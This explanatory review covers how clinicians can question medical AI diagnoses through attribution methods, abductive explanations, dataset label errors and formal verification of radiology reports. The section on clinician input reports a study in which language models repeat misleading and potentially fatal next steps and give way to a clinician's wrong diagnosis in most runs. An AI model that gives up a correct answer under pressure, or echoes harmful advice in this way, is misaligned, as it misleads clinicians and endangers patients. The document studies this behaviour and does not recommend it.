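Two explanation methods can name different causes for the same prediction and both be correct. For example, the risk model gives 50 points for a swollen calf, a flight or both, and 20 for a clear film. For a patient with all three findings, a method that deletes one finding at a time gives the calf and the flight 0 points each, because either is enough for the 50. It gives the film 20, so it names the film as the only cause. SHAP, which averages over every order of adding the findings, gives the calf and the flight 25 each and the film 20, so the film ranks last. The results differ because deletion measures how much the score would drop without one finding, while SHAP divides the whole score among the findings.

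Methods also differ in what they compare the patient with. Most people in an emergency department have no fever, so replacing this patient's normal temperature with a typical one would barely change the output, and "no fever" would be rated as having almost no importance. Replacing it with a temperature typical of pneumonia patients might change the output a lot. A clinician who expected pneumonia would want the second comparison, but the display may not show which one the developer chose.

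Some conflicts between explanations are simply errors. The explanation method LIME fits its weights to randomly altered copies of the patient's record, so two runs can rank the findings differently. Running the same method again is an easy check, and if the ranking changes, the clinician should ignore it.

If the lists are stable but still conflict, the clinician can conclude only that neither list gives "the" cause, not that the diagnosis is wrong. Here the conflict shows that the model treats the swollen calf and the long flight as interchangeable. Removing both together would confirm this. The clinician might then reasonably distrust the model, because a long flight alone is much weaker evidence of a clot than a swollen calf.

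Written reasons vary even more. Bolla and colleagues compared the concepts that different models cited for the same question, dividing the number that two models shared by the total number of distinct concepts they named. Two lists of five with one concept in common would score 1/9, or 11%. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists scored only 9% on average. Repeated runs of one model scored 3% to 14%. If the comparison counted synonyms as different concepts, the true overlap would be higher. Even so, a clinician who gets "embolism" from two language models shouldn't assume that both relied on the same evidence. Different reasons can be useful, because two sound arguments from different findings support a diagnosis better than one argument repeated. But if most of the cited findings had little influence on the answers, the second list adds little support.

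### When the clinician has already given an opinion

A clinician may also disagree with the explanation without testing it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how language models respond to such disagreement, using 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. These records give detailed accounts of hard-to-diagnose patients whose final diagnosis is known. The researchers cut each record off before the doctors' discussion. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model generated before answering. They ran each configuration 20 times per case and condition.

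In the first part of the study, each model produced a ranked list of diagnoses and next steps under three conditions: with the case alone, with the case and an expert clinician's list, and with the case and a misleading list. The expert list included the correct diagnosis. The misleading list left it out and replaced the expert's next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. Each model was instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

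The models' lists moved towards the expert's anyway. The share of runs that had at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's list rose from 66% when the models saw only the case to 94% after they saw that list. Seeing the list also raised the share of runs that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, with a significant gain in all 21 configurations. Some of this gain is copying, since the correct diagnosis was on the list, but Lopez and colleagues say they can't separate copying from better reasoning.

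The misleading list lowered inclusion of the correct diagnosis by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was significant in 14 configurations. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. The list omitted the correct diagnosis but contained no argument against it. Since the prompt asked for three to seven diagnoses, items copied from the list may simply have displaced the correct one.

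The models also repeated harmful advice. In at least one of its 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the misleading next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of a model's runs cut the average share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32% to 5%, and still retained 73% of the expert's helpful steps. A simpler remedy was to add a statement that the clinician was unsure and might have made errors. In the three models tested, this recovered the correct diagnoses lost to the misleading list and kept the benefit of the expert list.

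The researchers wrote those misleading lists themselves, but for five cases they also gave GPT-4o lists from real clinicians who had missed the diagnosis. In three of these cases, the model still included the correct diagnosis every time. In the fourth, the share of responses that included it fell from 100% to 78%, and in the fifth it fell from 90% to 2%. So an average over cases can hide a few in which the model almost always misses the diagnosis when the clinician has missed it.

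### When the clinician argues back

In the second part of the study, Lopez and colleagues took runs in which the model had seen the expert list and included the correct diagnosis in its own list, then asked the model to choose the single most likely diagnosis. A simulated clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a wrong one if it had chosen correctly. The clinician's message named a diagnosis, usually gave five reasons, and asked the model to state its final diagnosis, "unchanged or revised", and explain the decision.

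In one case, the correct diagnosis was pernicious anaemia, in which the body can't absorb vitamin B12. The clinician argued for an immune disease that destroys red blood cells and cited real findings, such as an enlarged spleen. A separate model, GPT-5.1, labelled whether the diagnosis had changed, and its labels matched human ones almost perfectly on 200 examples.

In the study, "corrigibility" is the share of initially wrong runs that switched to the correct diagnosis, and "resilience" is the share of initially correct runs that kept it. The table gives the rates of switching, so the third column is 100% minus resilience. The wrong diagnoses were described as hard to dismiss in the published case discussions.

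| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Accuracy in the two-diagnosis example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | 94% | 75% | 84% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86% | 46% | 88% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | 87% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 12% | 7% | 85% |

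Lopez and colleagues call the first three models conformist and the last two dogmatic. Most of the 21 configurations switched more often when the clinician was right, so the arguments had some effect beyond pressure alone. But models that readily accepted good corrections also tended to accept bad ones. More reasoning made GPT-5 harder to mislead but also harder to correct.

Of the 21 configurations, 20 switched less often to a proposed diagnosis when the case data contradicted it or no expert would have listed it. GPT-4o still accepted 79% of the diagnoses that only an inexperienced clinician might suggest. Giving reasons had mixed effects. GPT-5 without extra reasoning switched to a wrong diagnosis in 46% of runs when the clinician gave reasons and 17% when the clinician gave none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched less often with reasons (43%) than without (74%). The researchers suggest that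 it may treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement, but their experiments can't test that.

### What a model's agreement is worth

The last column of the table applies these rates to the earlier example, in which the clinician is right in 80% of cases and the system in 85%. It assumes that the clinician objects at every disagreement and then accepts the system's final answer. Final accuracy is then 68% (both right from the start), plus 12% (only the clinician right) times the rate at which the system switches when the clinician is right, plus 17% (only the system right) times the rate at which it keeps its answer when the clinician is wrong.

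A model that always gives way to the clinician ends up with the clinician's own 80% accuracy and corrects none of their errors, while one that never gives way keeps the system's 85% but makes no use of what the clinician knows. GPT-5 does slightly better than either extreme, though far below the 97% that a perfect arbiter would reach.

The clinician can also treat the model's response to an argument as evidence of who is right. Before the argument, the clinician is right in 41% of disagreements. If GPT-4o then switches to the clinician's answer, that figure rises only to 42%, because GPT-4o switches almost regardless of the argument. GPT-5 with reasoning seldom switches for a bad argument, so a switch raises the clinician's chance of being right to about 75%, but a refusal raises the system's chance only from 59% to about 64%. GPT-5 without reasoning shows the reverse pattern. Its refusal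 raises the system's chance to about 85%, while its switch raises the clinician's only to about 57%. A hospital would therefore need to know how its own model behaves before its clinicians could interpret a change of answer.

These percentages are illustrative because the rates come from difficult published cases and short, polished arguments. The expert's list given to the models also included the right answer, so models that still chose wrongly may have been unusually hard to correct. The researchers ran the models in December 2025 and January 2026, and later models may behave differently.

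Some of the published cases may also have been in the models' training data. Lopez and colleagues report no significant advantage on older cases, but their supplementary table shows one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the misleading list, the model's standard version included the correct diagnosis in 76% of runs on cases published before its training data ended and 59% on later ones. Without the list, the figures were 75% and 66%. The list therefore lowered the rate only on the newer cases, which are more like the patients a clinician will see.

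The simulated clinicians also drew their reasons from the case description, so they gave the models arguments but no new facts. The study therefore can't show whether the dogmatic models, which ignored most arguments, would also have ignored a new finding. A clinician who disagrees about the breathless patient may know about the unrecorded cough. A good system should change its estimate when told of the cough, but not when the clinician merely repeats "pneumonia". A clinician could test how a system responds to the cough by entering it in a fresh session without naming the diagnosis it supports.

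## Can one prove which patient data force a model's diagnosis?

For some kinds of model, a program can prove that certain patient data force the diagnosis, whatever the rest of the record contains. It does this by reasoning about all possible combinations of the data at once. Changing a patient's data and rerunning the model tests only the combinations someone tries, and thirty yes-or-no findings already allow more than a billion.

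Researchers call a minimal set of such data an abductive explanation. João Marques-Silva's survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the formal definition. Write the patient as a list of values v, with one value vᵢ for each feature i, such as age or temperature, and write κ(v) for the model's output. A set X of features is sufficient if the following holds:

For every possible patient x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

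X is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient, but removing any one of its features would make it insufficient. The name comes from abduction, which in logic means finding hypotheses from which an observation would follow. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the model's output as the observation and the patient's data as the hypotheses.

Suppose the system that examined the breathless patient outputs embolism if either of two rules applies, and pneumonia otherwise:

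- film rule: the chest film is clear and the calf is swollen
- flight rule: the patient recently took a long flight, the calf is swollen and there is no fever

The patient has all four findings, so both rules apply.

### Finding an explanation

A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once. To test whether some data force the diagnosis, a developer gives the solver the model's rules, the data to hold fixed, and the requirement that the output be something other than embolism. If the solver finds values for the remaining data that meet these constraints, the result is a counterexample, a possible patient with the same fixed data and a different diagnosis. If it proves that no such values exist, the fixed data force the diagnosis of embolism.

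Alexey Ignatiev and colleagues set out the standard algorithm in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018). The program starts with all the patient's data fixed and releases them one at a time, calling the solver after each release. If there is no counterexample, the datum stays out. If there is one, the program fixes the datum again. For the breathless patient, a run could go like this:

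| Datum released | Data still fixed | Can the output change? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear film | Calf, flight, no fever | No, the flight rule still applies | Leave out |
| Swollen calf | Flight, no fever | Yes, if the calf is normal | Keep |
| Flight | Calf, no fever | Yes, with no flight and a shadow on the film | Keep |
| No fever | Calf, flight | Yes, with a fever and a shadow on the film | Keep |

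The run ends with {calf, flight, no fever}. If the program had released the flight first, it would have left out the flight and then the temperature, and ended with {calf, film}. These are the patient's only two abductive explanations, and both are correct. Which one the program finds depends on the order in which it releases the data, so a clinician who sees only {calf, film} might wrongly conclude that the diagnosis depends on the film.

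One pass through the data is enough, because if releasing a datum allows a counterexample while many other data are fixed, it also allows one when fewer of those data are fixed. The resulting explanation is minimal in that no datum can be removed from it, but another explanation may be shorter, as in this example.

### What would have to change

The clinician who expected pneumonia may care more about what would have changed the output. The formal literature calls a minimal set of data that could do this a contrastive explanation. The breathless patient has three:

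- {calf}: with a normal calf, neither rule applies
- {film, flight}: a shadow on the film disables the film rule, and no flight disables the flight rule
- {film, no fever}: a shadow disables the film rule, and a fever disables the flight rule

Each abductive explanation must share at least one datum with each of these sets, because otherwise someone could change the output without touching the data that force it. Conversely, one can rebuild the abductive explanations from the three sets by finding the minimal collections that include at least one datum from each. The calf must be included because it is alone in its set. Adding the film covers the other two sets and gives {calf, film}. Without the film, covering them takes both the flight and the temperature, which gives {calf, flight, no fever}.

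*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this duality for machine-learning models, using an older result from research on locating faults in devices. A program can therefore compute one list and derive the other. The paper also shows that a contrastive explanation takes fewer solver calls to find.

If the clinician is right about a faint shadow on the film, {calf, film} no longer holds, but {calf, flight, no fever} does. The system will still output embolism, so arguing about the film can't settle the disagreement. The contrastive list shows what is worth rechecking: the calf, or the film together with either the flight or the temperature. If the swelling turns out to come from an old injury and the clinician removes it from the record, that alone changes the output. Rechecking the film was the best move in the likelihood-ratio table for the same patient, but that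 table described a different model.

Deleting findings one at a time, as in the tests on language models, would have found only the calf.

When a model has more than two possible diagnoses, the search must target pneumonia in particular, as with counterfactuals. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) notes that the definition is easy to adapt to a chosen alternative.

### What the guarantee covers

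The definition covers every possible patient, so someone has to decide which patients are possible. Without medical rules, a solver may return a pregnant man as a counterexample. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) adds rules about which values can occur together. This leaves fewer counterexamples to exclude, so an explanation can be shorter. For example, if the developer adds the rule that every patient without a fever has a clear film, then {calf, no fever} is enough to force embolism, and the flight can be left out of the explanation.

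This rule is false, because a patient with early pneumonia may have a shadow and no fever. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) extracts such background rules from training data, and a rule that holds for a few hundred patients in that data may still fail for the next one. A proof that relies on the rule is valid only for patients who fit it.

The guarantee also applies only to the label the model outputs. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) notes that the model's confidence may vary widely among the patients an explanation covers. The same explanation could guarantee the label "embolism" for one patient at 51% confidence and another at 95%, a difference that matters to a clinician deciding whether to order a scan.

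### Shapley values can rank an irrelevant datum first

In the strict sense used with abductive explanations, a datum is relevant to an output if at least one abductive explanation contains it. Marques-Silva and others have used this definition to test Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) found small yes-or-no functions in which irrelevant data receive a nonzero score and relevant data receive zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant one has the largest absolute score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are functions for which Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

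An invented example shows how this can happen. A laboratory machine tests each blood sample twice, and a program accepts the result if the two readings agree or the machine's warning light is off. Half of all readings are positive, the light is on for one sample in five, and the two readings and the light are independent, so the program accepts 90% of samples. For one sample, both readings are positive and the light is on. The two positive readings force acceptance and form the only abductive explanation, so the light is irrelevant. Yet each reading gets a Shapley value of about +18 percentage points, and the light gets about −27. In four of the six orders of adding the data, the light is added before at least one reading and cuts the chance of acceptance from 90% to 50%.

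One can defend the −27 on the grounds that the light did count against acceptance but the readings outweighed it. Shapley values measure average influence, not what forces the output for this patient. *Explainability is NOT a Game* rejects a similar defence based on the sign of the score, because the irrelevant feature in its tree plays no part in fixing or changing the output. The counterexamples mean that a clinician who disagrees with the output may waste time rechecking the top item on a SHAP list. It is less clear how often this happens in real diagnostic models, since a proof that bad cases exist doesn't show that they are common.

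### Which models are small enough

Finding an abductive explanation is computationally hard in general. The number of solver calls is manageable, but in the worst case the time for a single call grows exponentially with the size of the model.

Simple models avoid this problem. For a risk score that adds up points, the program can set every released finding to its least favourable value and check whether the total still passes the threshold, without using a solver. According to *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021), a program can quickly list every contrastive explanation for a decision tree, but not every abductive one. Solvers can handle rule lists and random forests, which combine many trees. Many of the models hospitals use to estimate risk from patient records are of these types.

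Proofs are harder to obtain for neural networks, and the guarantees are usually weaker. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) proves explanations by starting with a simplified version of the network and restoring detail where needed, but it considers only inputs within a fixed distance of the original. For a chest X-ray, such a proof might establish that the output stays "clear" if certain pixels keep their values and every other pixel changes only slightly in brightness. The shadow of an early pneumonia could change the brightness by more than that, in which case the proof would not cover it.

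*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gains speed by calculating outer bounds on how far the network's scores can move when some pixels vary. If the leading label stays ahead even at the bounds, the method can safely drop those pixels from the explanation. If it doesn't, the method keeps them, although the bounds may just be too loose. The resulting explanation still forces the output but may be larger than necessary, so the method also estimates how far it is from a minimal one. On medium-sized and large networks, *FAME* reports smaller explanations and shorter running times than with an earlier method, VERIX+. "Large" is relative to earlier work of this kind, and commercial language models are far bigger. A language model that reads free text also has no fixed list of findings to hold fixed or vary.

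### Does a model rely on the symptoms that clinicians rely on?

Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, use abductive explanations to check whether a model reaches a diagnosis for a clinician's reasons. They start from critical symptoms, findings that alone are enough for clinicians to make a positive diagnosis. A patient who has them is a critical case. Under their strict definition, the model's diagnosis of a critical case is aligned with clinical reasoning if it is positive and every abductive explanation for it contains the critical symptoms. Under a relaxed definition, only one of the explanations has to contain them.

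Suppose clinicians treated a swollen calf with a clear film as enough to diagnose embolism. The breathless patient's diagnosis would be aligned in the relaxed sense because of {calf, film}, but not in the strict sense, because {calf, flight, no fever} leaves out the film. The relaxed definition seems more sensible here, because a further sufficient reason for a diagnosis is a flaw only if it is medically unsound.

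Sonna and Grastien used three public datasets: 569 breast tumours from Wisconsin, 303 heart patients from Cleveland, and 1,242 respondents to a survey about mental health in technology companies, where the outcome is whether the person sought treatment. They converted the measurements to yes-or-no features and trained three classifiers: a single-layer neural network, a logistic regression, and a model they call SGD, after its training method, stochastic gradient descent.

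They first counted how often each feature mattered to positive outputs. In the breast data, the top feature for the neural network and SGD was a small "worst" radius of the cell nuclei (25 and 63 of 357 positive cases), and for logistic regression it was low concavity (23 cases). In the heart data, the top feature was having no major vessels coloured by fluoroscopy, an X-ray technique (41 of 165 positive cases for logistic regression and 47 for SGD). In the mental-health survey, it was US citizenship for two models and medical coverage for the third, which suggests that the models had learned who can get treatment. The breast counts are puzzling because every positive case should have at least one relevant feature, but the neural network's counts for all features add up to only 162. They may refer to distinct combinations of values rather than patients.

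No clinician supplied the critical symptoms. The researchers looked in the training data for combinations that occurred only in positive cases:

| Data | Critical property | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | Few concave points on the nuclei (mean below 0.033) and low texture (mean below 18.84) | 180 |
| Heart | Female, typical angina, no vessels coloured | 37 |
| Mental health | A combination of five features | 16, too few to pursue |

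None of the models misclassified a critical case in the breast or heart data, but this result is less impressive because the researchers had chosen each property for predicting the outcome perfectly in those data. The models' reasons matched the critical properties less well. SGD was the most aligned model on the breast data, but it relied on the critical property alone in only about 14% of critical cases. On the heart data, fewer than 6% of SGD's critical cases were misaligned, compared with about 14% for the neural network. Sonna and Grastien suggest, but did not test, that the heart models did better because their yes-or-no features were defined by clinical thresholds, while the breast features were split at the median.

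The alignment figures may be too high. The algorithm looks for misaligned cases by setting aside all the critical features and searching for an explanation among the rest, so it misses explanations that use only part of the critical property. For the breathless patient, the flight and the normal temperature can't force a diagnosis of embolism without the calf finding, so the algorithm would class the diagnosis as aligned even though it fails the strict definition.

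The printed algorithm also appears to contain a sign error. It checks whether some completion of the fixed data has the same diagnosis, whereas the standard algorithm checks whether some completion has a different one. The patient's own record always has the same diagnosis, so the algorithm as printed would class every correctly diagnosed critical case as misaligned. The reported results don't match this outcome, so the program probably used the correct test.

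### The labels appear to be reversed

A more serious problem concerns what "positive" means. The study treats it as having the disease, but its counts match the patients without it:

| Data | "Positive" cases in the study | Original description |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin breast tumours | 357 | 357 benign, 212 malignant |
| Cleveland heart patients | 165 | 164 without disease, 139 with disease |

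The breast figures come from the dataset's own description, in a copy at Florida State University, and match the documentation of a widely used copy, scikit-learn's *load_breast_cancer*. The scikit-learn copy lists malignant before benign, so benign has the code 1, which a user could easily take to mean "has cancer". The study's treatment of the features also suggests this mistake. According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995), "concave points" counts the indentations in a nucleus's outline. Few indentations are typical of benign tumours, yet the study presents few concave points, together with low texture, as sufficient for diagnosing cancer.

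The original documentation, reproduced in Hugging Face's *heart disease.names*, lists 164 patients without heart disease and 139 with it. In UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988), 0 stands for no disease and 1 to 4 for disease. The study's count of 165 patients with disease is one more than the number of healthy patients and far from 139. Pattabhi (2026), in *Typical Angina, Reversed*, identifies a 303-row copy on Kaggle in which the outcome is reversed. A reversed copy that had also lost one patient with disease and repeated one without it would label 165 patients as having disease and 138 as healthy. Mohiuddin, Hossain and Sayeed (2026), in *A comparative performance analysis of ensemble learning and regularized neural networks*, also report 165 patients with heart disease and 138 without, and found one duplicated record, so the same reversal has probably affected other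 work.

If the labels are reversed, every abductive explanation still holds, because the solver checks only whether a model's output can change. But the explanations would show what forces "benign" and "no heart disease". The finding that no model misclassified a critical case would mean the models recognised 180 benign tumours and 37 women without heart disease. It would not show whether the models missed cancers, the errors a clinician would most want to prevent.

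The heart data have another labelling fault. Pattabhi argues that the repository's documentation lists the chest-pain codes in reverse, so the code for "asymptomatic" marks typical angina, the chest pain most characteristic of heart disease. The coefficients of a 1986 study of the Cleveland patients come out right only if the codes are reversed. At the three other hospitals in the collection, 93% to 96% of the patients coded as asymptomatic had all three classic features of angina. It is therefore uncertain what kind of chest pain the 37 women in Sonna and Grastien's critical property had. Only 23 Cleveland patients of either sex have the code documented as typical angina, so Sonna and Grastien must have grouped the codes in some other way.

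Conventional models use only the codes, so they predict equally well with the documented names or the corrected ones, but language models read the names. Pattabhi gave three small language models each patient's age, sex and type of chest pain, and measured how often they scored a patient with heart disease above one without it. Qwen2.5-7B did so 46% of the time with the documented names, slightly worse than chance, and 79% of the time with the corrected names.

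A clinician who reads an explanation may notice that it has an effect backwards, as doctors did with the rule that asthma protects pneumonia patients. But people can also find a clinical reason for a reversed label. Pattabhi found 32 papers that applied SHAP to the heart data and stated whether a named type of chest pain raised or lowered the risk. In 22 of them the direction was wrong because of the documentation, and nine of those 22 gave a clinical reason for it, such as that severe heart disease often causes few symptoms. Pattabhi coded the papers alone and searched only for papers containing the word "asymptomatic", which probably raised the share of errors.

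## Can a solver check that a diagnosis follows from the reported findings?

A vision-language model, which takes an image and writes text about it, is far too large for the proofs described above, but a program can still check what it writes. In a radiology report, the findings describe what is visible in the image, and the impression gives the diagnoses. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the findings entail each diagnosis in the impression, meaning that the diagnosis must be true whenever the findings and a set of medical rules are true. The test uses only the report and these rules, so a hospital could run it on a new patient's report before anyone knows the correct diagnosis.

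### From a written report to a verdict

The vision-language model writes the report's findings and impression sections. A second language model, GPT-OSS-20B, marks each finding on a fixed list as true if the findings section affirms it and false otherwise. This translation of ordinary text into logic is called autoformalization. A simpler program picks out the diagnoses in the impression by matching them against a list of names.

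The medical rules form the knowledge base. GPT-5.2 drafted them from clinical guidelines, and clinicians audited and corrected them. For each diagnosis, a solver called Z3 then searches for a counterexample, as in the proofs about classifiers. With Φ for the findings, K for the knowledge base and d for the diagnosis, this is a situation that satisfies

Φ and K and not d.

If no such situation exists, the findings entail the diagnosis.

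The paper's example is the costophrenic angle, the sharp corner on each side of a chest film where the diaphragm meets the ribs. Fluid around the lung, called a pleural effusion, collects there and blunts the corner. Suppose the knowledge base has one rule about effusion, that a blunted angle means an effusion. There are then four possible verdicts:

| Findings section | Impression | Could effusion be false? | Verdict |
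|---|---|---|---|
| Blunted angle | Effusion | No | Supported |
| Blunted angle | No effusion listed | No | Missed |
| Sharp angle, or angle not mentioned | Effusion | Yes | Unsupported |
| Sharp angle, or angle not mentioned | No effusion listed | Yes | Correctly excluded |

Singh and colleagues also call unsupported diagnoses "hallucinated", but the test doesn't show that the model invented them. The model may have invented the effusion, or it may have detected the fluid and left the blunted angle out of its findings.

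A lookup table could apply a single rule like this one, but a solver becomes useful when rules interact, for example when one diagnosis excludes another. *RadHiera* (2025) uses no solver. It rewards a model during training if every diagnostic label in the impression also appears in the findings. That check relies on a labelling program to connect a blunted angle with an effusion, whereas a clinician can read and correct a rule in the knowledge base.

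### What the audit of seven models found

Singh and colleagues tested seven models, three general-purpose and four adapted to medicine, on chest X-rays from five public datasets. They define soundness as the share of a model's claimed diagnoses that its findings entail, and completeness as the share of the entailed diagnoses that the model claims.

The scores they report don't fit these definitions. For Llava-Vicuna-7B, they give a soundness of 0.956 and a precision of 0.475, although both terms should refer to the same fraction. The reported columns agree with one another if soundness is instead 1 minus the share of *all possible* diagnoses that the model claimed without support, and completeness is 1 minus the share that it missed. "All possible" means every diagnosis on the list for every case, and most of those are neither entailed nor claimed. Working back from the reported scores gives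 these approximate counts:

| Per 1,000 possible diagnoses | MedGemma-27B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Llava-Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 69 | 95 | 40 |
| Unsupported | 19 | 6 | 45 |
| Missed | 28 | 127 | 161 |
| Correctly excluded | 884 | 772 | 754 |
| Reported soundness | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.956 |
| Soundness as defined | 79% | 94% | 47% |
| Reported completeness | 0.972 | 0.874 | 0.839 |
| Completeness as defined | 71% | 43% | 20% |

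The reported scores overstate every model's performance. A model that left every impression blank would have a reported soundness of 1, and with Llava-Vicuna's findings its completeness would be about 0.80. Singh and colleagues set a soundness target of at least 0.99 for clinical use. Qwen3-VL-8B meets this target by its reported score, but no model meets it by the written definition of soundness.

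The models differ either way. MedGemma-27B is fairly consistent. Qwen3-VL-8B rarely claims a diagnosis without support but leaves out more than half of the diagnoses its own findings entail. Llava-Vicuna-7B makes more unsupported claims than supported ones. The usual measures of report quality, which count words shared with a radiologist's report, were close to zero for all seven models and could not have shown these differences.

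### Deleting unsupported diagnoses

The solver can also delete unsupported diagnoses from the impression. Singh and colleagues tried this on two datasets labelled with the diseases present, CheXpert and NIH-CXR14. Precision, here the share of claimed diagnoses that match the labels, rose for every model, by 0.2 to 17.8 percentage points. Recall, the share of labelled diseases that the model reported, fell by 1.0 to 9.2 points.

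The findings entail every diagnosis that passes the filter, so soundness as defined should now be exactly 1. The reported values run from 0.931 to 0.978, probably because the researchers scored the diagnoses on these two datasets against the labels. For every model, the fall in completeness is about 21% of the fall in recall on CheXpert and about 8% on NIH-CXR14, as one would expect if all the models shared one answer key. If so, "soundness" measures how rarely a model claims a disease that the labels don't list. An entailed diagnosis can still lower the score because the model misread the film, a rule is wrong, or the label is wrong.

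On that reading, one can estimate how many right and wrong diagnoses the filter deleted:

| Model and dataset | Right diagnoses per 1,000 possible | Wrong diagnoses per 1,000 possible | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B, NIH-CXR14 | 33 → 30 | 50 → 22 | 40% → 58% | 39% → 36% |
| MedGemma-27B, CheXpert | 30 → 17 | 70 → 40 | 30% → 30% | 14% → 8% |
| Llava-Mistral-7B, CheXpert | 21 → 13 | 75 → 32 | 21% → 29% | 10% → 6% |

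On CheXpert, the filter deleted about 42% of MedGemma-27B's correct diagnoses and 43% of its wrong ones, so deleting claims at random would have worked about as well. Singh and colleagues describe the loss of recall as small, but it is small in percentage points because the model found few of the labelled diseases even before filtering. On NIH-CXR14, the filter deleted more than half of the same model's wrong diagnoses and only about 9% of its correct ones.

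A clinician who disagrees with an AI diagnosis can weigh the verdict "unsupported" by its likelihood ratio, as with any other finding. On NIH-CXR14, a wrong diagnosis from MedGemma-27B was about six times as likely as a right one to get this verdict. On CheXpert the ratio was about 1, so the verdict was almost no help in judging whether the diagnosis was right.

### What the guarantee depends on

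Singh and colleagues guarantee that the impression follows if the findings are correct, the translation is faithful and the rules are right. They leave the radiologist to confirm the findings.

A solver that takes the system's findings as given cannot settle whether the breathless patient's film shows a shadow. The radiologist still has to judge that, which is the harder part of the job. Few radiologists need help inferring an effusion from a blunted angle, but they may well disagree about whether the angle is blunted.

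Experts in formal verification checked the translation on 100 examples and found no errors. If 3% of all translations were wrong, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no errors, so the check is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), which has the same lead author, describes translations that drop a requirement or reverse an implication and still produce the same verdict as a correct translation, so the solver's verdict won't reveal these errors.

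Filling in a fixed list of findings is an easy translation task. Language models make errors much more often when they have to write the whole logical problem. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), five models translated legal questions into code for a solver, and the resulting answers were wrong in 25.5% of cases for the best model and 63.2% for the worst.

Contradictions are a particular danger because they make the solver accept any diagnosis. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists them among translation errors. Suppose a report describes the lungs as normal in one sentence and mentions a shadow in another, the translator marks both as true, and a rule states that normal lungs have no shadow. These statements can't all be true, so the solver can't find a situation in which they hold and a given diagnosis is false. It therefore classes every diagnosis as entailed, even an unrelated one such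 as a broken rib. The remedy is to run the solver on the findings and rules alone and reject the case if they can't all be true. *Know Your Limits* applied such a check to its premises, but the procedure that Singh and colleagues describe doesn't include one.

The rules can also be medically wrong. Old scarring of the lining around the lung blunts the costophrenic angle too, so with the simple rule above, the solver would produce a logically valid proof that a patient with only scarring has fluid.

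### Findings that the report leaves out

The translator marks a finding false if the report denies it or doesn't mention it. Treating everything unstated as false is called the closed-world assumption. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) contrasts it with the open-world assumption, under which unstated facts remain unknown.

Singh and colleagues defend the closed-world assumption on the grounds that radiologists don't normally mention significant findings that are absent. *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating radiology reports, partly supports this. It notes that radiologists often leave negative findings unstated, though it keeps "unmentioned" as a separate label. But according to *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026), some radiologists describe every normal and abnormal finding, while others list only the abnormalities most likely to matter for the patient.

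Radiologists also leave visible findings out of their reports. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) compared original CheXpert reports with radiologists' new readings of the same films. The original report didn't mention an enlarged heart in 43.8% of the cases where at least one of two readers thought it was definitely or probably present. This was the highest rate among the three findings studied, though the standard was generous, since one reader's "probably" was enough. The original radiologists may have judged borderline hearts not worth mentioning. Even so, the result makes it hard to justify a rule that treats unmentioned findings as absent.

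The assumption is most harmful when the clinician has noticed something that the system didn't report. Suppose the clinician sees a shadow at the base of the lung, which the system's findings don't mention, and the knowledge base contains the earlier rule that a clear film and a swollen calf mean embolism. The translator marks "shadow" as false, so the film counts as clear, and the solver proves embolism. The clinician is told that the diagnosis is "supported" and may reasonably conclude that the system looked for a shadow and found none, although the proof relies on the findings not mentioning one.

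*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026), a method for checking medical reasoning against guidelines, avoids this by giving each statement one of four values: entailed, contradicted, both or unknown. A condition with several parts is entailed only if every part is. If the report says the calf is swollen but doesn't mention the shadow, the film rule's condition would be unknown, which would point the clinician to the missing observation. The value "both" would keep a contradiction in the report from proving every other statement.

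An open-world check also has a drawback, because medical rules have exceptions. If the corrected effusion rule is "a blunted angle means an effusion unless there is scarring", an open-world solver can't conclude that there is an effusion until the report rules out scarring, which few reports would do. A closed-world solver can apply the rule because it assumes there is no scarring when the report doesn't mention any.

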